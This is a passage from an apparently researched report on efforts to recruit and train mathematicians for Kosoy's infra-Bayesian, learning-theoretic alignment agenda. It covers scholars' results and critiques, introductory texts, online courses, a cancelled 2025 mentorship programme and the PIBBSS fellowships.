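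They still have to start cooperating at the same time, since a player who sees an unexpected defection will give up the hypothesis it was testing. Gabor handles this with what she calls password hypotheses. Under such a hypothesis, the opponent will cooperate for good once the player has made a particular sequence of moves, as long as the player cooperates too. If both players try many passwords of different lengths, they may eventually each finish one in the same round. Each then sees the other start to cooperate, as its hypothesis predicted, so neither has a reason to stop cooperating.

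The result depends on the players' initial beliefs. A player with slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses than its opponent will run out of them sooner. It may then settle for a pattern in which the opponent defects every fourth round, which gives it an average of 1.5 per round and the opponent 2.25. A player with far fewer will soon settle for 1, which it can guarantee by always defecting. It will probably keep defecting, because the hypothesis that anything can happen is simple and impossible to refute. If it does, both players end up defecting forever and get 1 each per round.

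Gabor proves one part of this. If a player's list includes a true hypothesis, and somebody who knew it was true could guarantee an average of *v* a round, then a sufficiently patient player who follows the rule will also average at least about *v*. In outline, the player never drops the true hypothesis, because nothing contradicts it, so it always acts on a hypothesis under which it can average at least *v*. Either the player gets that much, or it sees a contradiction and drops the hypothesis permanently. This can happen only a finite number of times, so the loss from those early mistakes becomes negligible in a long enough game.

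The proof also requires that players can undo their experiments. Some opponents cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever. A player who defects once to test such an opponent can never again earn more than 1 a round. Gabor rules this out by assuming that the player can always return to the starting point, which avoids the problem of traps, which ALTER had included among its prize topics.

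The claims about cooperation are conjectures. One is that in games with a single Pareto-optimal outcome, the probability that players find it approaches one as their lists of password hypotheses grow. Another is that two players will end up either close to a Pareto-optimal outcome or in a pattern where one gets only what it could have guaranteed alone. In a later review, Kosoy called the argument "pretty informal" and said that nobody had yet stated even a rigorous conjecture. She still considered the idea new and possibly the key to a theory of many agents, but admitted that she was hardly impartial because the work was based on her own and she had supervised it. She also noted that researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning had published somewhat similar ideas by 2013.

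Both projects started from Kosoy's ideas, and neither produced a finished theory. A few months of part-time guidance seems to have been enough for an able scholar to reach an open problem and work through the first cases. Gabor's main theorem is not hard, and the hard part of the project remains to be done. Kosoy had claimed that her agenda contained many problems people could start on right away. The scholars did start on them, but solving one would evidently have taken much longer than a MATS stream.

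### Matolcsi's critical review

Matolcsi spent his time as a scholar asking what infra-Bayesianism had achieved. In February 2023 he published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* and a technical companion on performance guarantees. MATS later linked to the review for applicants to the second stream, so they could read a former scholar's objections before committing.

The companion piece gives another example of how learning can fail without realizability. Action X always has a loss of 0, and action Y always has a loss of 1. After each move, the agent observes a 0 or a 1, which it believes is a fresh random draw. The agent is given a policy that plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, then switches to X for good.

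If the draws are fair, the chance that the pattern is still intact halves on every round. The expected number of times the agent plays Y is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2.

A loss of 2 over an unlimited lifetime is negligible, so by the usual standard the agent has learned successfully. But if the real environment alternates between zero and one forever, the agent loses 1 on every round. Matolcsi admitted that the example was contrived, since it is hard to see why anyone would end up with such an agent. Kosoy's programme is about proofs, though, and the usual guarantee doesn't rule such an agent out.

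The infra-Bayesian guarantee forbids an agent from having high regret on any of its own hypotheses. It therefore rules out an agent that does much worse on the alternating sequence than it could have done by always playing X, provided that one of the agent's hypotheses lets an adversary choose any observations at all. The adversary would choose the alternating sequence on purpose, and the agent would have high regret on that hypothesis.

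Matolcsi then looked for bad behaviour that the new guarantee still allows. He imagined an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. If something unexpectedly good happens elsewhere, such as a change in the weather, the guarantee no longer stops the agent from touching the stove again. Kosoy answered with a simple model of the same problem. On each round the agent loses 1 if it sees a bad observation and nothing if it sees a good one, plus 0.1 if it takes a useless action. If an adversary chooses the observations, the best the agent can guarantee is a loss of at most 1 a round, by never taking the useless action. But a policy of taking it after every good observation has the same guarantee, because each good observation puts the agent 1 ahead of the worst case and the action loses only 0.1 of that.

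Kosoy accepted that the regret bound allows this, but doubted that a natural algorithm would do it. An agent using a rule like UCB would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made touching it useful. She also suggested that an agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses may never be able to rule that out, so it might have to touch the stove occasionally. Matolcsi agreed that the problem might be unavoidable but still found the behaviour weird. The disagreement matters for alignment because Kosoy wants to prove that an AI is safe, and a bound on total loss does little to constrain any particular action the AI takes. Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees proved so far were "pretty weak", though he thought the theory might plausibly bring researchers closer to better ones.

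In April 2023 he wrote a simpler explanation of the theory, for which he won a small prize. While writing it, he added a more general complaint. He distinguished internal results, which matter only to people who already use a theory, from external results, which answer questions that others were asking anyway. Complex analysis has many beautiful theorems, but he thought it became so widely studied because mathematicians could use it to prove things like the prime number theorem. He credited infra-Bayesianism with one external result, its treatment of Newcomb's problem. He also thought people overestimated what it could do. A group of young researchers had once written to ask him whether they could combine several competing scientific theories in a single infra-Bayesian model.

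Kosoy replied that the distinction depends on the original question. If the aim is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, a regret bound for such agents is already part of the answer. The bandit results are toy models, but they may be necessary steps towards bounds strong enough to indicate that an algorithm is close to general intelligence. She was comfortable with a programme that had no practical applications for a long time. This is a reasonable defence of foundational research, but it gives outsiders little help in deciding whether to join. A mathematician choosing between fields will usually want to see a few external results first.

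Matolcsi's comments also suggest that the theory takes a long time to learn. He had studied it as a scholar and was explaining it to others, but when Kosoy pointed to a list of its main results, he wrote that he did not understand one of them well enough to comment. He was also unsure about the work on Newcomb's problem, which had not been his research direction.

### The monotonicity principle

Matolcsi's most serious technical objection concerned infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory that Szucs later applied to quantum mechanics. Kosoy had already found that agents in this theory obey what she called the monotonicity principle, which means they can only act as if their utility function never assigned a negative value to any event. Such an agent can count more happiness as a gain but cannot count more suffering as a loss. Matolcsi argued that, given one further assumption, the same problem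 would arise in infra-Bayesianism generally.

The assumption is that running a perfect simulation of a person being tortured on two computers is not twice as bad as running it on one. Matolcsi has this intuition, and Kosoy shares it. Perhaps the second copy makes no difference at all, or perhaps each new copy adds less harm than the one before. Matolcsi's argument requires only the second, weaker claim.

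Suppose an agent receives an offer. If it creates a new person and tortures them for a hundred years, a child will get an ice cream. Let the torture subtract 100 from the value of the world if it happens anywhere, let further identical copies subtract nothing, and let the ice cream add 1. An ordinary agent that believes no such torture is taking place compares the two options like this:

Refuse: 0. Accept: −100 + 1 = −99.

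It refuses. But an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about anything it has no information about. It has never seen the inside of a quark, so it plans as though the quarks were full of tiny copies of every possible horror, including this one. It makes no such assumption about the ice cream, because extra ice cream would be good news. Its comparison is:

Refuse: −100. Accept: −100 + 1 = −99.

The agent accepts. The result is almost the same if each extra copy does some harm, but less than the one before it. If *n* copies subtract 100 × ln(1 + *n*) and the agent assumes that a billion already exist, one more subtracts about a ten-millionth, far less than an ice cream adds. The argument fails only if every copy is as bad as the first. Matolcsi pointed out that this would mean reworking infra-Bayesian physicalism, which relies on a strong form of the assumption that copies don't count.

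Kosoy agreed that the principle was a serious problem. According to Matolcsi, she had sometimes considered accepting it anyway, reasoning that an AI that spent resources on creating suffering would have less left for creating happiness, and so would not create much suffering. He strongly opposed this reasoning.

In her reply to his post, she argued that infra-Bayesianism by itself does not imply the principle. An agent must also hold that anything might be simulated somewhere, without giving that possibility any probability. Physicalism includes this assumption because it makes hypotheses behave well mathematically when the agent moves to a more detailed theory of physics. She suspected that learning would require this good behaviour, but nobody knew whether it was necessary. She also said she did not intend to build a powerful AI on the first set of philosophical assumptions that came to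 mind.

Her correction is sound. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't stay pessimistic about everything. If it keeps seeing an unbroken chair, it learns that something prevents the chair from breaking. But it can't learn this way about places it will never observe, and Matolcsi's argument depends entirely on those. To avoid the conclusion, someone would need a good reason to rule out hidden copies of suffering while keeping the mathematical advantages that led Kosoy to allow them.

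Other readers suggested different repairs. One observed that assuming the worst works well where random changes usually do harm, as in a human body or a city, but badly in places that are already worse than random. For example, a student who scores 5 percent on a test with five choices per question would do better by guessing, which scores about 20 percent on average. Similarly, meteorites falling on a minefield might improve it. This commenter proposed giving a completely randomised world the value zero and having the imaginary adversary push everything towards zero. Such an adversary would have no reason to fill the quarks with torture. The commenter did not know how the change would affect the existing proofs.

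Another commenter objected to the assumption about copies, because an agent that cares less about each additional copy will value variety for its own sake. It might create the best possible lives first, then gradually worse ones because they were new. Matolcsi said he preferred this to a universe full of identical beings, although he did not want anyone to build an all-powerful utilitarian AI.

The objection came from a scholar who doubted much of the agenda, but it eventually benefited the agenda by becoming a research topic. In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a version of physicalism without the principle.

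### The scholars afterwards

Gergely Szucs is the only scholar known to have taken a job on the agenda. When he and Kōshin announced an online mathematics course in January 2025, they wrote that Szucs, who has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford, had been working with Kosoy for the past two years. His involvement therefore dates back to the first MATS stream. He meets even the strictest standard for a recruit, since he was still working on the agenda two years later, but by July 2025 he had decided to leave both mathematics and AI alignment.

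His case suggests that a mentorship stream was a better hiring test than the job advertisement or the prize. Kosoy could watch him work for several months before anyone offered him a long-term post, and he could find out whether he liked the subject. She mentioned his appointment when she advertised the second stream. He was also the type of candidate ALTER had been looking for in 2022, so the stream may have mattered mainly because it brought a trained mathematician into contact with Kosoy.

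Matolcsi moved into AI governance and describes himself as an employee of the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for AI. He still writes about AI and philosophy in his own name, recently on international coordination on AI, infinite ethics and where Bayesian priors come from. The last two subjects relate somewhat to what he studied under Kosoy, but he is not working on her agenda. He counts as trained and as a gain for the wider field.

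The logic project's co-author, harfe, has kept up with the mathematics but has no known job in it. In the comments on Kosoy's 2023 overview, harfe questioned a proposed measure of how strongly a program pursues a goal. Roughly, the measure is the length of the shortest program that achieves the goal equally well, minus the length of a description of the goal. But a program can consist of a general search routine, a description of the goal and a setting for how long to search. Subtracting the description leaves only the routine and the setting, which can both be very short, so a powerful optimiser might get a low score. The argument was heuristic, as harfe said, but it identified a weak point in the definition.

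In 2025 harfe, a scholar from the first stream, found a gap in another of Kosoy's conjectures. She had proposed a condition for a credal set to be the single best option for some decision-maker who judges sets by their worst cases. A set can't be the only best option if another option lies inside it, because its worst case can't be better than the smaller set's. harfe showed that Kosoy's condition allowed this for the intervals from 0 to *x*, for every *x* up to 1, and suggested a way to strengthen it. Few people could have made this correction, and harfe was still willing to do so two years after the stream. It is unclear what harfe does for a living.

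The later careers of Malyasova and Gabor are also unknown. None of the five is known to have gone on to academic mathematics or theoretical computer science.

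## The call for interest, the courses and the introductory texts

The MATS streams took only a few people each winter, and Kosoy wanted them to arrive knowing most of the mathematics. Other efforts were meant to widen the pool of candidates. Some were for mathematicians who might work on alignment if contacted, and others were for readers who had tried to learn infra-Bayesianism and given up.

### A list of interested people

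In November 2023 David Manheim of ALTER posted a public call for anyone working on mathematical approaches to alignment, or interested in doing so, to leave their contact details on a form. The group behind the call included people from MIRI, MATS, PIBBSS (which runs a research fellowship) and Timaeus (which studies how neural networks develop during training). Manheim named seven programmes or research groups as examples, one of which was the LTA.

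Manheim wrote that most of this research took place outside universities, much of it went unpublished, and the people involved were scattered. The group hoped to support academic conferences, pay for people to attend research seminars, and pass on openings for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. It would keep the list private and use it to decide whom to invite. Manheim wanted to hear from people at every level of seniority, including professors, and asked academics to say if they wanted to help connect the field with universities.

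ALTER reported that by December the organisers had "well over 100 responses" and had begun putting people in touch with one another. That is far more than the one entry ALTER's prize received, but filling in a form takes minutes, and ALTER did not say how many respondents were mathematicians or cared about the LTA in particular. The respondents count as interested, the weakest of the four standards for a recruit.

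The organisers also had little to offer them. By mid-2024 MIRI was moving away from mathematical research, and ALTER wrote in an update that it was trying to help others in the field find a way forward. Its sister project in the United States had made another hire by then, but it was Alexander Appel, who had helped create infra-Bayesianism. ALTER did not mention the list in that update or the next two.

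### Why readers gave up on the original posts

Anyone on the list who wanted to learn infra-Bayesianism would probably have started with Kosoy and Appel's posts from August 2020. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they warned that readers would have to absorb "a tower of novel concepts" and could not do it in one sitting. They organised a group reading on a Discord server to answer questions and, they hoped, find collaborators.

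The first post gives an example of why the theory needs more than sets of probability distributions. An agent watches a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called Copy, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In another, called Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know how likely either environment is. Saying "tails" after tails is optimal in both, so the agent only has to decide what to say after heads.

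| Plan | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

By the worst-case rule, the agent should plan to say "tails" every time. But once the coin lands heads, saying either "heads" or "tails" will earn 1 or 0, depending on the environment. If the agent considers only these remaining rewards, the worst cases are equal and it no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To get the right answer, it must remember that the possibility of tails contributed 0.5 to its expected reward in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. If it weights the rewards after heads by one half and adds those amounts, it gets the figures in the table again.

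A patient reader can work through this on paper. Kosoy and Appel then replaced distributions with measures, whose total need not be one. They also allowed negative measures, which they admitted were "a bit odd" and appeared only in intermediate steps. Finally, they replaced sets of environments with functions that take a policy and return a set of these new objects. All of this came in the introduction, before the second post defined an infradistribution, the central object of the theory.

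The text also fell behind the theory. In a later review of the first post, Appel wrote that he could now explain much of the material better from scratch. For instance, the trick of giving the agent infinite reward if a prediction about it is false had looked like a hack in 2020, but now followed naturally from the mathematics. He was writing a "living textbook" that he would keep up to date. When somebody asked for a copy to use in a curriculum, Appel instead recommended his "infra-exercises", a set of problems from which readers could rebuild a good part of the theory. He thought people would learn more from these than from the old posts, though he admitted the exercises did little to explain why anyone should want the theory. The first part of the exercises came out in September 2022, and LessWrong's list of posts on the subject doesn't include a second.

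### Explanations by other people

The first outsider to write a guide was Adam Shimi, later a judge for ALTER's prize. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, Shimi (2021) said that Kosoy and Appel were good at giving intuitions and that the difficulty came from the theory itself. He had to go back and forth between "twenty Wikipedia pages" to follow the measure theory and functional analysis. To simplify the theory, he assumed that only finitely many outcomes are possible. A measure is then a list of numbers, one for each outcome, which the reader can picture as a point in ordinary space, and linear algebra is enough for most of what follows. Even so, he suggested spending between two hours and a whole afternoon on his summary.

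Shimi also set out the assumptions behind the work. He wrote that most alignment researchers would welcome mathematical guarantees, but that some doubted useful ones exist. Better teaching would not have recruited those researchers, because they disagreed with the purpose of the theory.

In March 2022 MIRI decided to pay someone to make infra-Bayesianism understandable to more people. Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, called the theory very promising and compared it with logical induction, an earlier MIRI theory about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. Both work even when the agent can't model the world exactly. With logical induction, researchers can prove limits on how badly an agent predicts, but struggle to prove limits on how badly it decides. Infra-Bayesianism gave them a systematic way to prove limits on bad decisions.

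The advertisement reached at least one group of academic mathematicians a day later, when Morgan Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared it on an online forum for category theorists under the label "Not category theory". Rogers described the job as producing teaching materials, such as a textbook and exercises, for a field whose most advanced frameworks only a few people could follow.

Responses on the alignment forums showed how badly someone was needed. One reader with a mathematics background had once been excited about rigorous alignment work but had "bounced off" the existing texts. This reader could not tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. Another had read four of the posts and still could not say in words what an inframeasure was. Someone replied with a clear summary in a few paragraphs, but had forgotten why an agent can't simply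 update every distribution in its set, which the coin example is meant to show.

Kosoy gave the reason and added that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published the correct update rule in 1993. She considered the main novelty of her work with Appel to be combining imprecise probability with reinforcement-learning theory. For an economist or decision theorist who knew the 1993 paper, her explanation would have been a much easier starting point than the 2020 posts, but it was in a comment.

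Two more introductions appeared in May 2022, and a series of videos for beginners followed in September. Judging by votes on LessWrong, readers wanted these. The video series has 140 points, MIRI's job offer has 130, and the original introduction has 111. Gabor's research on haggling has 30, and the post by Szucs and harfe on infra-Bayesian logic has 15. Voting takes almost no effort, though, and many voters may have hoped that someone else would learn the theory and tell them whether it mattered.

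In August 2023 Lorxus, who probably submitted the only entry for ALTER's prize, published *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a long technical introduction. Another writer soon published a companion piece that introduced it to readers who found it too hard.

The cheapest attempt was a bounty. In March 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered 500 dollars to anyone who would explain infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and other people added 980 dollars. Nobody did exactly what he asked. In May he paid 75 percent of the pool, or 1,110 dollars, to David Matolcsi for an explanation that used no mathematics. Wentworth thought it the best conceptual account so far and the only one that took a really different approach from the original. Its main weakness was that it did not connect the ideas to the formal theory. The bounty produced a useful text in about a month, but Matolcsi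 was a former MATS scholar who had already spent months on the subject.

### What else a newcomer had to read

Recruits had to learn more than infra-Bayesianism. In 2023 Kosoy published her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which she had previously sent only to people who asked. Requests were increasing, and she decided that publishing a flawed list was better than waiting for a perfect one. She admitted that she had not read every book on it cover to cover.

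The main entries in the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* include 15 books on general mathematics and AI theory, which come before the research papers. Kosoy usually recommends particular chapters, such as three from a textbook on probability and four from one on functional analysis. The subjects still range widely, from bandits to the lambda calculus (a formal language for describing computation). A doctoral student in machine learning theory may know several of them well and never have studied the others. Kosoy continued to use the list with her MATS scholars, and she recommends her recorded MATS lectures as a complement to it.

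### Brittany Gelb's introduction

Kosoy and Appel now tell newcomers not to start with their own sequence, because its notation is obsolete and they did not design it for teaching. They recommend *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* by Brittany Gelb, a mathematician who began a doctorate at Rutgers University in 2021. Gelb had worked on topological data analysis (the study of the shape of data) and had led a group in an alignment reading seminar at Princeton. Her work as lead writing tutor at her undergraduate college and as a mentor to students in measure theory was good preparation for writing an introductory text.

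MIRI commissioned the work, and Gelb continued it at CORAL, the research group that Kosoy now leads. She published the five parts between May and December 2025. It is unclear whether she got the commission through Demski's advertisement. The US National Science Foundation separately supported her doctoral research.

Gelb's first part contains a betting game that shows what credal sets are for. There are two yes-or-no questions, and Bob, a Bayesian, thinks each has an even chance of a "yes". An opponent called Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and Bob's bets, chooses which question to ask. Bob wins 1.10 if he is right, loses 1 if he is wrong, and may refuse to bet. He assumes that his bet has no influence on the answer, so he expects

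½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1 = 0.05

and accepts. But if the answers are independent, he has only a one in four chance of being right about both questions. In every other case Omega can ask one that he will get wrong. His real expectation is

¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set that leaves open how Omega chooses the question. For any bet she could make, some distribution in the set gives her a negative expected payoff, while refusing always gives zero, so under the worst-case rule, she refuses. Bob could also avoid the loss, as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* acknowledges, but he would have to give up his assumption about cause and effect and adopt an odd picture of the world. One reader called this the best explanation of the subject they had seen.

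Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) orders its topics very differently from the 2020 posts. She reviews ordinary reinforcement learning in the second part, introduces credal sets in the third, and leaves the more general objects until the fifth. The fourth part covers Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Gelb describes a version in which the agent has a credal set for the next state instead of exact probabilities.

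Suppose a robot has a 0.2 chance of reaching the exit from one room and a 0.5 chance from another. A simpler model can treat the two rooms as one state, with a chance anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. The robot then doesn't have to learn to tell the rooms apart, and a performance guarantee proved in the simpler model still holds in the building. This is an ordinary engineering reason to want credal sets, even for a reader who doesn't care about Newcomb's problem.

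Gelb's main text is almost as long as the one it replaced. By LessWrong's estimates, her five main posts take 79 minutes to read and the three main posts of August 2020 take 82. Her separate proof sections are much shorter, at 24 minutes compared with 153, because she covers a narrower part of the theory. Working through any of these proofs would take longer than the estimated time. Where she proves an old result again, as in *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability*, she gives more detail than the original.

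Readers of her third part soon discussed whether she had defined regret in the right way. One had followed the theory far enough to question this definition, one of its central ones, and propose an alternative. A reply explained that the alternative would not help when the true environment is missing from the hypotheses.

### The 2025 online course

In January 2025, Szucs and Kōshin announced an online course for people who wanted a teacher. Kōshin came from the Monastic Academy, a Buddhist training community in the United States. The idea came from a set of problems that Szucs had written for an AI safety workshop in the summer of 2024. They wanted to teach everything needed to solve the problems, but realised that this would take a long time, so they decided to test demand with a six-week course on the first topics, from mid-March to late April.

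The course took 24 hours in total, with a one-hour video lecture, an hour of discussion and about two hours of problems each week. Students needed degree-level mathematical skill, but not a degree. Applicants wrote up answers to two questions, one fairly easy and one hard. Szucs and Kōshin accepted partial solutions because they wanted to find a group with similar ability and adjust the course to it.

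Registration cost 200 dollars, mainly to discourage people from dropping out. Students would get back 25 dollars for each week they attended and 50 more for finishing, so those who completed the course would pay nothing. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body that was already paying for research by Kosoy's group, made the refunds possible.

The syllabus was mostly classical learning theory, including a framework called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A typical result gives the number of random examples a learner needs. Suppose it has a finite list of H hypotheses, one of which is true, and picks any that fits all the examples. A hypothesis that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time fits n examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). Adding this up over the whole list gives at most H × e^(−εn).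 To keep the risk of picking such a hypothesis below δ, it is therefore enough to have

n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,000 hypotheses, 231 examples are enough to keep the error to at most 5 percent, with a 1 percent risk of failure. The proof is short, but it uses realizability, the assumption that infra-Bayesianism was invented to relax. Students would have needed further courses to reach infra-Bayesianism.

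Szucs and Kōshin called the number of applications very promising, but they did not report how many people applied, enrolled or finished. The comments under the announcement suggest that the audience was mixed. One person had only school mathematics and asked which textbooks would help with the entry questions, and another felt underqualified. Others asked for recordings or a second round.

They eventually got the recordings, which Kosoy posted as *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers* (2025) on 1 October, with the homework and lecture notes. She intended them for people who wanted to do research on the agenda but had to catch up first. She named the organisers as Szucs and Alex Flint, who is evidently Kōshin. According to a comment under her post, there were no plans to run the course again, but anyone interested should get in touch. By then Szucs, who had given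 the lectures, had left the field. Recordings help people who are already determined to learn the subject, but viewers cannot ask questions, and teachers cannot see which students are most promising.

### How much better teaching could achieve

The agenda clearly lost some readers because of poor exposition, including people with mathematical training who had been sympathetic at first, but it is harder to say how many researchers it lost. Lorxus is the best example of someone who learned from the texts and then attempted something new, and that attempt did not lead to a job. Most of the books on Kosoy's list are standard textbooks, so even a perfect introduction to infra-Bayesianism would leave a newcomer with a lot to study. As Matolcsi had argued, readers who could not tell whether the theory was worth their time also needed evidence that it had achieved something.

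The attempts came too late to settle the question. Gelb finished her introduction more than five years after the original posts. By then, ALTER had closed its job search and its prize, and both MATS streams were over. Much of the delay was due to the shortage of researchers that the texts were supposed to relieve. Appel wrote the exercises, Szucs taught the course, and Kosoy and Hanna Gabor commented on Gelb's drafts, so the few people who could do the research also had to explain it.

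Other organisations have since begun to teach some of the background. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* come from a full-time alignment course for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The course runs in person every second month and lasts a month, several times the 24 hours that Szucs and Kōshin asked for. *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course at the Fields Institute in Toronto, has room for 60 students and covers learning theory, game theory and logic, among other subjects. Students who come to Kosoy's agenda from courses like these would still have to learn infra-Bayesianism, but her group would no longer have to teach them the rest.

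## The cancelled 2025 mentorship programme and the PIBBSS fellowships

In February 2025, a month before the online course began, Kosoy proposed a mentorship programme of her own. MATS had organised her earlier streams, but she would have to find the money and arrange everything for this programme herself. In *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, she was still working out the logistics and funding, and asked interested people to fill in a form.

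### The plan for the summer

Kosoy expected to accept two to four people for three months, from about 31 May to 31 August. They would receive a stipend, though she did not say how much. Most of the work would be online, but in June the group would meet for a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe, with travel and lodging paid. Outstanding participants would be "prime candidates" for grants or research posts that she hoped to create.

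Kosoy had in mind doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics or computer science. She did not require formal credentials, but applicants had to have proved non-trivial original theorems. The MATS stream had listed this only as a trait of an ideal candidate, so the requirements were now stricter, at least on paper. Applicants also had to be considering alignment research as a long-term career, and a strong candidate would have a publication, a preprint or something comparable. Kosoy planned to send out a test of several mathematical problems in early April, and applicants would have until 1 May to return their solutions.

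The work sounds easier than the entry requirements suggest. Participants would pick a project from Kosoy's list, alone or in a group. Typically, they would take an existing idea in the agenda and write a more detailed or rigorous explanation of it for the Alignment Forum, possibly proving some basic results. Kosoy compared these projects to those of her MATS scholars. She presumably asked for experienced mathematicians because she wanted people who could later take on harder problems. But a forum post adds little to an academic CV, and a doctoral student might have preferred to spend the summer on a paper.

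One topic on the list was metacognitive agents, which learn about the results of computations as well as about the outside world. Kosoy had sketched how such an agent might cope with traps, the irreversible mistakes that make ordinary regret bounds impossible. Suppose a robot has to make 30 decisions in a row, with two options each time. It has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and can easily calculate the chance of the next observation. But there are 2³⁰ possible sequences of decisions, about a billion, which is too many to compare one by one. A simple rule might be enough, for example that the robot never does lasting damage if it stays away from the stairs. The robot can search for such rules by running its model as a simulation, in which a fall does no real damage, and then follow the best rule it finds.

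This helps when the agent's model already contains the answer but working it out directly would take too long. It would not help an agent choose between two doors if the agent has no information about which is better. Kosoy thought that an efficient way to learn such rules probably exists under suitable assumptions, but she had not proved it. A participant could have stated the assumptions precisely and proved the claim for one simple class of rules, which seems a reasonable summer project.

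### Modest interest and no money

In a comment under her proposal, Kosoy wrote that interest so far was "modest". She asked people who had decided against applying, and people who might be qualified but were not interested, to explain what had held them back and what would change their minds.

Only one reader answered directly. They had put off deciding until after the online course on learning theory, because the timing made the course and the programme seem vaguely connected. The two were in fact connected through Szucs. The course ran until late April and applications closed on 1 May, so anybody who waited for it to end would have had very little time left for the test. The reader did not say whether they met the requirements.

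Another reader wanted to see the list of projects before applying, because the application would take a considerable amount of time. In response, Kosoy added examples to the proposal, which had not included any.

Both problems were easy to fix, but two comments can't explain why more qualified people didn't apply. The mathematicians Kosoy most needed to hear from may never have seen the post, and those who saw it but didn't care about the agenda had no reason to comment. The online course is a more informative comparison. Its organisers were pleased with the number of applications, but they asked for much less time and no research experience, whereas Kosoy asked for a whole summer and a record of original theorems. Many people were apparently curious about the subject, but far fewer were both qualified and free to do research on it.

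Kosoy later added a note to the proposal saying that the programme would not happen that year "due to lack of funding". She did not say how many people had applied or whether any were good enough. The programme had only two to four places, so modest interest could have been enough to fill it. Since the reason she gave was funding, the cancellation does not show that too few suitable mathematicians applied.

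She probably did not need a large sum. At 4,000 dollars a month, the rate PIBBSS offered its fellows in 2026, stipends for four people would have cost 48,000 dollars for the three months, excluding the workshop. That is slightly less than the prize ALTER offered in 2022, which was never awarded.

The two shortages may have made each other worse. Applicants had to prepare for a test without knowing whether the programme would take place, and a funder might have wanted to see strong applicants before paying for it. Kosoy faced both problems again when she tried to raise money for a third researcher at CORAL. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* lists failure to find a suitable person as the first risk, and the appeal raised nothing.

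### Matthias Mayer and the 2026 fellowship

In the note about the cancellation, Kosoy advised people who wanted her mentorship to apply for the PIBBSS fellowship. PIBBSS pairs researchers from fields that study complex and intelligent behaviour, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics, with mentors in AI safety. The organisation that runs it is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. By joining as a mentor, Kosoy could supervise people without raising money for their stipends.

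ALTER reported in July 2025 that Kosoy was mentoring Matthias Mayer at PIBBSS. It did not describe his project, and no publication from it is known. Kosoy had hoped to train two to four people that summer, but Mayer is the only fellow she is known to have had. He counts as trained if he completed the fellowship, but there is no sign that he took a job working on the learning-theoretic agenda afterwards.

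For the summer of 2026 Kosoy reused much of her cancelled plan. PrincInt supplied the rest.

| | Cancelled programme, 2025 | PIBBSS fellowship with Kosoy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months, from about 31 May | Three months, June to September |
| Place | Online, with a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe | London |
| Pay | Stipend of unstated size, plus workshop travel and lodging | 4,000 dollars a month, plus housing support |
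| Requirements | Original theorems and a serious interest in alignment | The same, plus any criteria set by PIBBSS |
| Project | One from Kosoy's list, usually leading to a forum post | The same |
| Prospects | Grants or posts that Kosoy hoped to create | Possibly a paid fellowship at CORAL |

The fellowship gave participants a definite income and the company of other researchers, and applicants no longer had to wonder whether the programme would go ahead. But a summer in London could be harder to arrange than one mostly at home, particularly for someone with a family.

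Kosoy also announced her place in the programme very late. LessWrong's *PIBBSS*, an index of posts about the fellowship, dates her call for applicants to 14 January 2026, the day of PrincInt's deadline. Unless PrincInt accepted late applications, anyone who first heard of the fellowship from Kosoy had less than a day to apply. She may still have found fellows among people who had applied without knowing about her. But the fellowship was for researchers from many fields, and few neuroscientists or political theorists would have met her requirements. PrincInt was also advertising postdoctoral posts for mathematicians at the Fields Institute in Toronto, so the best-qualified readers of its announcement had another option.

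PIBBSS confirms that the summer fellowship took place in London, but neither PIBBSS nor Kosoy appears to have announced whether she took on any fellows or what they worked on. No papers or posts by any fellows she took on are known, but this isn't strong evidence of failure, because the fellowship ended only in September 2026 and her earlier scholars often took longer to publish.

It is also unclear whether anyone has received the further fellowship at CORAL. Kosoy had said it was for exceptional fellows and would depend on funding, among other things. PIBBSS had therefore solved the money problem for only three months, after which CORAL would have to pay any good fellow it wanted to keep.

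The next PIBBSS cohort will meet in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. It has room for about 20 researchers, who will get $3,000 a month, accommodation, meals on working days and a return flight. The announcement does not name the mentors, so it is unclear whether Kosoy will be among them. More than 73 people have completed the fellowship since 2022, and PIBBSS lists Anthropic, Google, Oxford, Harvard and the UK's AI Security Institute among the places they went next. A mathematician who did well under Kosoy would probably also have offers from outside the learning-theoretic agenda.

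### What one mentor can supply

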